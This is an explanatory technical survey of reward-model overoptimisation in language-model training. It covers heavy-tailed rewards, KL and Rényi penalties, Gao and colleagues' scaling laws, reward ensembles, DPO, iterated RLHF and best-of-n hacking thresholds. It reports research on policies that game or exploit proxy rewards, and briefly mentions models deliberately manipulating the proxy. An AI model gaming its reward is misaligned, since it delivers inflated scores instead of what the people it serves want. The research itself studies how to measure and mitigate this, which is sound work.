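A crude example shows how the gain disappears. Suppose true values are standard normal, and a bug adds thousands of points, a different amount each time, to the scores of a random 1% of candidates. If the bug has affected none of the $K$ candidates, the one with the highest true value wins. Otherwise the one with the biggest glitch wins, and its true value averages zero. The winner's expected true value is therefore about $0.99^K m_K$. This is 1.39 with ten candidates, 1.53 with 20, 0.92 with 100 and practically zero with 1,000. (Subtracting a constant from every score would make the scores unbiased without changing who wins.)

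### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting policy. They hope that a policy that stays close to its starting point can't exploit the reward model's errors very much. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

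Suppose the starting policy's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, so that one answer in a billion has a reward above 1,000. If a new policy gives such answers in 1% of cases and otherwise behaves as before, the average reward rises by about 15, because these answers have an average reward of 1,500. The KL divergence is only 0.15, since the policy has changed in only 1% of cases. If the new policy instead gives answers with a reward above a million in one case in 100,000, the average again rises by about 15, but the KL divergence falls to 0.0003. If rewards were normally distributed, raising the average by 15 standard deviations would require a KL divergence of more than 110.

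The average true value hardly rises if true values have a light-tailed distribution. When true values are standard normal under the starting policy, a policy with KL divergence $D$ can raise their average by at most $\sqrt{2D}$, which is 0.02 in the second case. The post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out that such a policy would also be hard to detect, because it matches the starting policy almost all the time.

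The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow, which could allow real improvement. They are more pessimistic when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once the average reward is large, a policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

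They also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. On 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, the rewards from Starling 7B, an open reward model, looked approximately normal. On random strings of tokens the evidence was less clear. A direct search for high-reward strings found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and raise the average reward by about 0.019. The paper prints 0.026, which doesn't match its other figures. A better search might find more problematic strings, but nothing found here resembles the policies in the theorem.

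Heavy tails are more plausible when the reward comes from an open-ended environment. The post gives the example of agents that exploit a physics simulator to reach values thousands of times greater than normal. It suggests bounding the reward, or limiting how much more likely the policy can make any one action.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large changes in probability more severely. The version of order 2 is

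$$D_2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \ln \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)} .$$

For the two policies above it is 11.5 and 18.4, so the rarer exploit now incurs the larger penalty instead of the smaller one. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the rise in reward, for a family of tails heavier than exponential but lighter than any power law. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did.

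### Goodhart's Curse

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Yudkowsky coined "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of this law with the optimizer's curse. He argues that an agent optimising a proxy will tend to find the places where the proxy is too high, even if the proxy is unbiased. A more powerful agent searches more options and so finds larger errors. On this view, a lucky cross-validation score and an answer that a reward model overrates are both upward errors that a search has found.

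Critics on the forum LessWrong made Andrew Gelman's point that an overestimated option can still be the best one available. Stuart Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* supports them in one case. If every possible error in the proxy is as likely as its exact opposite, the possible errors cancel out, and maximising the proxy is still the best policy. The page on *Goodhart's Curse* also acknowledges that when two normal variables are positively correlated, selecting on one works well for the other, and that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse.

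The theorems about tails supply some of those conditions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise proves that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful. But most of these results assume that the error is independent of the true value, and small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

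Kwa and colleagues give an example in which more accurate scores make selection worse. True values are standard normal. Candidates with true values between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all the others have no error. If everyone had the noisy scores, $\beta$ would be one fifth and the expected true value would grow without limit as the score rose. With exact scores for the best candidates, an extreme score nearly always belongs to a mediocre candidate with a large error. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected true value as 0. It is actually 1, because among the noisy candidates those nearest 1 need the smallest error.)

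Selection on a proxy with unbiased errors can even favour the worst candidates. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs such a case. In a simple version, true values are again standard normal, and candidates with a positive true value have no error. A candidate with a negative true value $v$ gets an error of $+v^2$ or $-v^2$ with equal probability. A candidate with a true value of −4 can then score $-4 + 16 = 12$. Such candidates are far more common than those with a true value of 12, so nearly all candidates that score 12 or more have true values of −4 or less.

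Dependence can reverse the Gaussian result too. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the true value and the error to have a covariance $c$, and the slope $\beta$ becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)+c}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)+2c} .$$

The assumption that the true value $X$ varies more than the error $Z$ keeps the slope of true value on score positive. Without that assumption, the slope can be negative. For example, if $\mathrm{Var}(X) = 1$, $\mathrm{Var}(Z) = 4$ and the covariance of $X$ and $Z$ is $c = -1.5$, the slope is −0.25, so true value falls by a quarter of a point on average for each additional point of score.

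The Gaussian formula describes both settings only under fairly strong assumptions. The errors must be unrelated to true value, have the same variance for all candidates and be light-tailed, and optimisation must amount to choosing from a fixed population of candidates. Cross-validation doesn't always meet these conditions. In the large-sample approximation for regressions with useless predictors, a chance correlation raised a model's score and lowered its true performance by the same amount, so the slope of true performance against score was −1.

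Reward models probably violate independence as well. Kwa and colleagues suggest that large upward errors may come from features that people dislike, so that selecting for the error also selects for worse answers. They think this is the most likely reason why Gao and colleagues saw the true value fall, because the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. Scott Garrabrant's post *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* treats regression to the mean, which the Gaussian formula describes, as only one of three mechanisms behind Goodhart's curse.

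## A reward model tested against a known gold reward

An experimenter needs a gold reward to find out whether a reward model's errors are independent of an answer's quality. Getting one from people is expensive because measuring small differences takes many judgements. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They could then compute the gold score of anything a policy produced.

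### A large reward model as the judge

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. They used the starting policy to generate pairs of answers to many kinds of instruction, and the gold model to pick the better answer in each pair, which gave 100,000 comparisons. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on nine-tenths of these comparisons and kept the rest to check the proxies. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and the variance of the gold scores to 1.

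The gold model always preferred the answer it scored higher, even when the two scores were nearly equal. Human judges often disagree, but these labels contained no noise, so the proxies' mistakes came from limited data and limited models. In a forum discussion of the paper, Gao, posting as leogao, listed three gaps between a proxy and human intent. The experiment measures only two of them: a reward model doesn't capture its training data perfectly, and it becomes less valid on answers unlike those data. It leaves out the third, which is any difference between what judges choose and what people really want.

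One of the test questions was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers it picked one about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 it picked one about a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores for a single question vary erratically, and a clear trend appears only in averages over many questions. The gold model also rated the pothole above the sponge, which is the correct answer, so its scores are the truth only because the experiment defines them that way.

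### Two curves

For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the starting policy depends only on $n$. Rank all the answers that the starting policy might give by their proxy scores, and let $u$ be the share that score below a particular answer. For a single random answer, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ answers it has density $nu^{n-1}$. If ties are negligible, the divergence is therefore

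$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n} .$$

This is 1.4 for ten answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and fitted a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d) .$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and can depend on the proxy. A larger $\alpha$ means a steeper early rise, and a larger $\beta$ means the gains wear off sooner. The square root is a natural scale because, as the previous section showed, a normally distributed score can rise by at most $\sqrt2\,d$. But the formulas come from trial and error, not from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite.

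The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. The distance and the gold score at the peak are

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta} .$$

Beyond $d^*$, choosing from more answers raises the proxy score but lowers the gold score, which is turnover. At $2d^*$ the gain in gold score has disappeared. (The maximum occurs at a distance of $\alpha/2\beta$, which a caption in the paper wrongly gives as the maximum score.) With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 with a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 answers. Halving $\beta$ doubles the peak to 2.5, but reaching it would take about 200 billion answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and its height is $\beta d^*$.

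Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to $n = 1{,}000$. They then ran an experiment with up to 60,000 answers, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. That prediction is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data already seen, though the new range extends the old one by only 30% when measured by $d$. They also extrapolated the reinforcement-learning curve from small distances to large ones, but they had chosen its form after seeing the data at large distances. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

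### What changed the gap and what didn't

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. With the policy and the amount of data held fixed, the best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fit every proxy, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. These trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size.

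More comparisons also raised the gold score and narrowed the gap, but the coefficients followed no simple rule. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. To check whether the small data sets had simply allowed too few training steps, Gao and colleagues measured log loss on unseen comparisons, for which guessing gives 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, and four passes gave 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The improvement therefore came mainly from new comparisons, and repeating the old ones didn't improve the gold score at all.

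Overoptimisation was similar for the two policy sizes tested. The policy with 6 billion parameters performed better before optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, and gained less from it. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is somewhat surprising, because one might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence that capability doesn't matter.

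Surprisingly, the KL penalty did not change the policy's gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. It only made the policy stop moving away sooner, so stopping training early would have worked just as well. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. In the forum discussion, leogao guessed that the penalised runs did something odd in the many extra steps they took to travel the same distance. He was less sure of the KL penalty result than of the others because it was sensitive to the training settings.

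KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. The gold score peaked and declined at far larger KL divergences under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. A policy's KL divergence can also grow without its answers improving, for example when it settles on one of two equally good answers. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first but eventually reached a higher gold score.

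### Why the gold score falls

Independent Gaussian noise can't make the gold score fall, so either the noise wasn't Gaussian or something other than independent noise caused the fall.

To describe the possibilities, Gao and colleagues use the four kinds of Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018):

- *Regressional*: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.
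- *Extremal*: selection leads to unusual cases, where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- *Causal*: the chooser's own intervention breaks the relationship.
- *Adversarial*: an agent with different goals breaks it.

Answer length can illustrate the middle two. For an extremal effect, suppose longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, and at some point the extra length stops helping. For a causal effect, suppose long answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long. Making an answer longer without adding information then raises its proxy score but not its quality. Gao and colleagues expect causal effects to look much like regressional ones in their data. They didn't expect adversarial effects, because their models couldn't deliberately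 manipulate the proxy, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

They think that the $\beta$ term, and so the turnover, comes mostly from extremal effects. They attribute the difference between $\alpha$ and the slope of the proxy score to regressional effects. A commenter in the forum discussion doubted that the effects separate so neatly. Gao replied that the part of the regressional effect caused by noise that meets the Gaussian formula's assumptions can be separated out, but agreed that the rest is blurry.

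The extremal explanation relies on *distribution shift*, a change in the kind of answer that the reward model has to score. The proxies learned from typical answers, but an optimised policy gives unusual ones. Even best-of-n selects unusual answers, although it draws every answer from the starting policy. The 90,000 training comparisons contained 180,000 answers, and only about three of these would be among the top 1 in 60,000 for their question by proxy score, yet best-of-60,000 typically selects such answers. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

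Heavy-tailed noise is the main alternative explanation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. Kwa and colleagues favour an explanation based on dependence between error and quality, but they concede that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open models they tested.

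The shape of the best-of-n curve gives a reason to side with Kwa and colleagues. The fitted gold score eventually drops below zero, meaning the selected answers are worse than the starting policy's. Independent errors with the same distribution for every answer can't make selection worse than a random pick, however heavy their tails. If the formula holds that far, at least some of the error must depend on the answer's quality.

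The errors in this experiment don't fit neatly into the usual distinction between overfitting and over-optimisation. In Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an overfitted model does well on its training data and badly on new data from the same task, while an over-optimised model really does improve at the proxy, but the proxy "was never quite right". In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the labels were exactly right by the gold standard, and proxies with more data or more parameters came closer to it. Much of the proxies' error, like the error in cross-validation, would therefore change with fresh data, although it was fixed once a proxy had finished training.

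### Noisy labels and several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and their proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Under best-of-n, they tested up to 12,500 answers. They also ran a version with a random 25% of the labels reversed, because human judges typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. They reproduced Gao and colleagues' results qualitatively.

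As a remedy, they trained five reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting values and a different order of examples. They scored each answer either by the lowest of the five scores or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods eliminated turnover under best-of-n. The final gold score was about 30% higher than with a single proxy when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. A simple average of the five scores didn't prevent turnover with noisy labels, because one model's large overestimate can still raise the average.

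All five models were trained on the same comparisons, so they could differ only through chance in training. Penalising their disagreement can remove only errors that they don't share. Because the penalty was enough to stop the decline, many of the errors that best-of-n exploited probably arose by chance in a particular training run. A bias in the judges would affect all five models alike, so the penalty would not remove it.

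Under reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced the decline in gold score that follows its peak, but eliminating the decline also took a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. This is consistent with the finding that a penalty acts like early stopping, since stopping early also forgoes gains that the policy could have made with a better reward model.

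### A rule for the amount of data

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the gold rewards of different answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy learns from $M$ comparisons and has a KL divergence of at most $K$, its average gain in gold reward is at most

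$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}} ,$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

The limit from $K$ applies to any normally distributed reward. The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The policy has no information about other answers, so it can do no better than find the best of those $2pM$. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about $\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$ standard deviations, the approximation also used in the first table.

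They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, and for each proxy found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. With the smallest proxy and clean labels, the predicted rule, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. A line in $\ln M$ did almost as well as the predicted rule, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, the predicted rule fitted significantly better than $\ln M$.

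Either way, the returns to more data diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 1.4. The close fit from 600 comparisons upwards also makes a threshold near 2,000 unlikely here, so the one Gao and colleagues found may have been particular to their models or training.

The rule also suggests that developers should let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the data, because the comparisons can't support any further gain once $K$ exceeds roughly $\ln(pM)$. The theory explains why the gains stop, but it doesn't explain why the gold score then falls. In Aouad and colleagues' construction, the proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward, for the same reason that correctly shrunk scores remove the winner's curse. The gold score can fall only because real reward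 models overrate some answers that their training data barely covers.

### Learning from comparisons without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons directly. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In effect the policy acts as its own reward model, with a reward proportional to

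$$\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} .$$

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that use no separate proxy. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the results to summaries written by people. Where they allowed large KL divergences, the policies were often at their best after seeing only a quarter of the training data.

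Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but not the particular formula. GPT-4 is also only another judge, so a fall in these win rates is weaker evidence than a fall in a known gold reward.

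Policy size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference policy and got worse almost immediately, while the largest was the least affected. The results are compatible because in direct methods a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't stop the decline.

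Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that many different policies can fit the same comparisons. Suppose there are three possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy, and the data contain only two comparisons: one judge preferred the first answer to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. DPO then only requires the policy to give these two answers equally often. A policy that gives each of them half the time fits perfectly, but so does one that almost always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real data sets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so policies that fit the comparisons equally well can behave very differently elsewhere.

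Ordinary validation may not reveal which policies are bad. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship, among models of the same size, between the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting preferences and the quality of the policy's summaries. Gao and colleagues had earlier found weak evidence that separate reward models with equal validation loss resist optimisation equally well.

Later work has reduced the problem for direct methods. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) used a gold reward model as the judge on the same summarisation task. Under a weak KL constraint, all but one of the earlier methods it tested still over-optimised. A version of DPO that reweights the training examples by importance sampling avoided the decline and stayed much closer to the reference policy.

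### Fresh labels between rounds

If the decline comes from distribution shift, developers could collect new comparisons on the optimised policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. Suppose that a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, that distances add up, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. Each round then gains $\frac dk\big(\alpha - \beta\ln\frac dk\big)$, and the total is

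$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k) .$$

New labels therefore add $\beta d\ln k$ to the gold score. The formula also implies that the peak is $k$ times as high and $k$ times as far away, which can't hold for arbitrarily large $k$. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled new answers to 1,000 instructions. They then trained a new proxy and optimised a policy with 410 million parameters against it. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the improvements faded after about the third. Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best.

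In the pooled version, the new labels may have helped because they came from an optimised policy or because there were more of them, since the last proxy had four times as many comparisons as the first. Wolf and colleagues separated these explanations in another version by training each proxy only on the latest round's comparisons and restarting the policy from the same point every time. The last proxy then had no more data than the first, but its data came from an optimised policy. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero at KL divergences above about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at those divergences. This is fairly direct evidence for distribution shift, although this version had only four random repetitions instead of the usual eight.

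In their experiments, policies that continued from where they had stopped often failed to recover from over-optimisation in an earlier round, even with a new reward model. The results therefore don't support the assumption that a policy can simply continue. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice, but it loses the distance already covered, which the formula assumes is kept. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds in every version they tried.

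## Best-of-n sampling with a misaligned scorer

Among language-model methods, best-of-$n$ sampling is the most similar to picking a statistical model by its validation score, since both keep the highest-scoring of $n$ candidates. They differ mainly in the result of scoring the winner again.

| | Picking a model by validation score | Best-of-n with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | fitted models | answers to one prompt |
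| Main source of error | luck in the validation cases | fixed mistakes in the reward model |
| Scoring the winner again | fresh cases give a new score, usually a lower one | the reward model gives the same score |
| What would reveal the optimism gap | more data of the same kind | a better judge |

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both sorts of error in one experiment. A policy proposed up to 75 short movements for a simulated robot arm, a second simulator scored each for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the one with the highest score. They put errors into the scoring simulator only, then scored the chosen movement again without them. In one condition, they added random errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects, so running the faulty simulator again would have given a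 different score. In another, the arm in the scoring simulator responded too strongly to commands, so running it again would have repeated the error.

With 75 candidates and random errors, the chosen movement scored 0.190 on average, but only 0.020 when scored without errors. With the over-responsive arm, the figures were 0.031 and 0.026. Scores vary much more under random errors, but the gap between the two scores was larger even relative to the typical spread among candidates, at about 1.5 standard deviations compared with 0.24 for the over-responsive arm.

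The robot finished its task safely in 43.8% of runs without selection and in 49.8% with an error-free scorer. Random errors lowered the rate to 44.5%, removing nearly all of the gain, while the over-responsive arm removed about a third of it. A fixed error is harder to detect than a random one, though it isn't necessarily worse if the two differ in size.

### The hacking threshold

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the effect a winner's curse and ask how large $n$ should be. They replace each answer's proxy score with its rank $u$ among all the answers the starting policy might give, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so this doesn't change which answer wins. If $r(u)$ is the true reward (their term for true value) at rank $u$, the winner's expected true reward is

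$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du .$$

The *hacking threshold* is their name for turnover, the value of $n$ beyond which the true reward stays below its level at the threshold. (The printed definition takes the largest value with this property. Every value past the peak has it too, so the definition should take the smallest.)

An invented example shows how a small group of overrated answers can produce a threshold:

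| Proxy rank | True reward | Share of winners, $n=1$ | $n=16$ | $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bottom 50% | 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| next 40% | 5 | 40% | 18.5% | 0% |
| next 9% | 8 | 9% | 66.6% | 36.6% |
| top 1% | 1 | 1% | 14.9% | 63.4% |
| **Average true reward** | | **3.73** | **6.40** | **3.56** |

An answer from the top 1% wins if at least one of the $n$ draws comes from that group, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$. At first, extra draws mostly replace mediocre answers with good ones. After $n = 16$ they mostly replace good answers with overrated ones, and by $n = 100$ the winner is on average slightly worse than a random answer.

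### Four regimes

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways in which the true reward can change as $n$ grows. Changing the true rewards in the example produces each of them:

| Regime | True reward, from bottom group to top | Average at $n=1$ | $n=10$ | $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | 2, 5, 8, 9 | 3.81 | 7.05 | 8.63 |
| Reward hacking | 2, 5, 8, 1 | 3.73 | 6.28 | 3.56 |
| Reward "grokking" | 5, 4, 2, 9 | 4.37 | 3.37 | 6.44 |
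| Immediate decline | 8, 5, 2, 1 | 6.19 | 2.95 | 1.37 |

They identify the regime from the slope of $r(u)$ at the two ends of the ranking. The slope at the top does determine what happens when $n$ is large. But the slope at the bottom doesn't determine how the curve starts, because

$$f(2) - f(1) = \int_0^1 r(u)(2u-1)\,du = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(r(u),u\big).$$

Drawing a second answer helps exactly when true reward and proxy rank are positively correlated over the policy's ordinary answers. A modest random sample is therefore enough to check how the curve of true reward against n starts, but the curve at large n depends on answers that such a sample rarely contains.

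Their main theorem, that $f$ either always moves in one direction or has a single turning point, holds if $r(u)$ itself turns at most once. As $n$ grows, best-of-n shifts its weight towards higher-ranked answers, and this kind of averaging can smooth out turns in $r(u)$ but can't create new ones. However, they state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. If $r(u) = u - u^{10} + 0.5u^{100}$, the expected true reward is 0.41 for one answer, 0.53 for three, 0.31 for 50 and 0.46 for 1,000, so $f$ turns twice.

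Khalaf and colleagues title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows answers to improve steadily as n grows. If the answers that the reward model ranks highest are in fact the best, there is no threshold beyond which a larger n makes the results worse.

### A race between right and wrong answers

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows how a threshold can arise on problems where each answer is either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for right answers and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ for wrong ones. A second draw helps if $\mu_c > \mu_w$. For large $n$, however, the highest score comes from the group with the larger standard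 deviation, even if its mean is lower.

Accuracy therefore rises and then falls when right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. The best score among $n$ draws grows roughly like $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. Setting the two groups' best scores equal gives the point where wrong answers catch up:

$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If right answers lead by 1 point on average and the standard deviations differ by 0.5, this is about 7 draws. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, it is about 3,000. Noisy bad candidates beat precise good ones for the same reason in the earlier example of unequal noise, although the spread there came from random measurement error. Here it comes from a fixed scorer that rates some wrong answers very highly and others very poorly.

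Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a mathematics or programming problem. Right answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, a combination that leads to a fall in accuracy as n grows. In some settings, accuracy rose and then fell. The same pattern often appears on mathematics problems when the scorer is a classifier trained to recognise reasoning that ends in a correct answer.

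### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, looks for the threshold using a sample of answers that have both proxy and true scores. The true scores might come from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every answer. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to ranks and finds the $n$ at which the slope of $f$ is zero:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0 .$$

The factor $1 + n\ln u$ is negative for ranks below $e^{-1/n}$ and positive above, so raising $n$ slightly makes answers below that rank less likely to win and answers above it more likely. At the threshold, the gains and losses in true reward cancel.

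In Khalaf and colleagues' own toy example, the true reward is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, which peaks at a rank of about 0.92. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then proportional to

$$\frac{n}{(n+12)(n+13)} ,$$

which is largest at $n = \sqrt{156} \approx 12.5$, so 12 and 13 draws do equally well. On a scale where the best possible answer scores 1, the expected true reward is 0.19 for one draw, 0.68 for 12 and 0.32 for 80.

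HedgeTune can also tune two gentler methods. *Soft best-of-n* draws $n$ answers and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the answer's proxy score. Setting $\lambda = 0$ makes every answer equally likely, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n. *Best-of-Poisson* draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The average number of draws can be any value from 1 upwards, so developers can adjust it more finely than a whole number $n$.

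### What hedging achieved

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They set the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring summaries, where they reversed the relationship. They then measured how often the selected summary's true reward beat that of a random summary by at least 10%. With about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-n with a tuned $\lambda$ did about 10% better on this measure than ordinary best-of-n, even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of summaries. This shows that hedging works when the proxy misranks the top-scoring summaries, although the researchers introduced that error deliberately.

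A second experiment used reward models whose errors arose in training rather than by design. Khalaf and colleagues took 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts from Coste and colleagues' data and treated an established reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies with only 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either none or a quarter of the labels reversed. They trained each version four times.

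The true reward rose and then fell in some of these runs, more clearly when the proxy had noisy labels or fewer comparisons. In these cases a well-chosen $\lambda$ reached the same peak as the best $n$ and then stayed nearly level as the number of draws grew. In other runs the true reward fell from the start, and the best policy was to ignore the proxy. By the covariance formula, a fall between one draw and two means that the proxy's ranking was negatively correlated with the gold reward, which is a more basic failure than over-optimisation. In a few runs the true reward fell or stayed flat before a late rise, which stopping early would have missed.

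The conference version added tests on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two benchmarks of difficult questions, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. Khalaf and colleagues report in their slides that hedging also reduced the problem in these tests.

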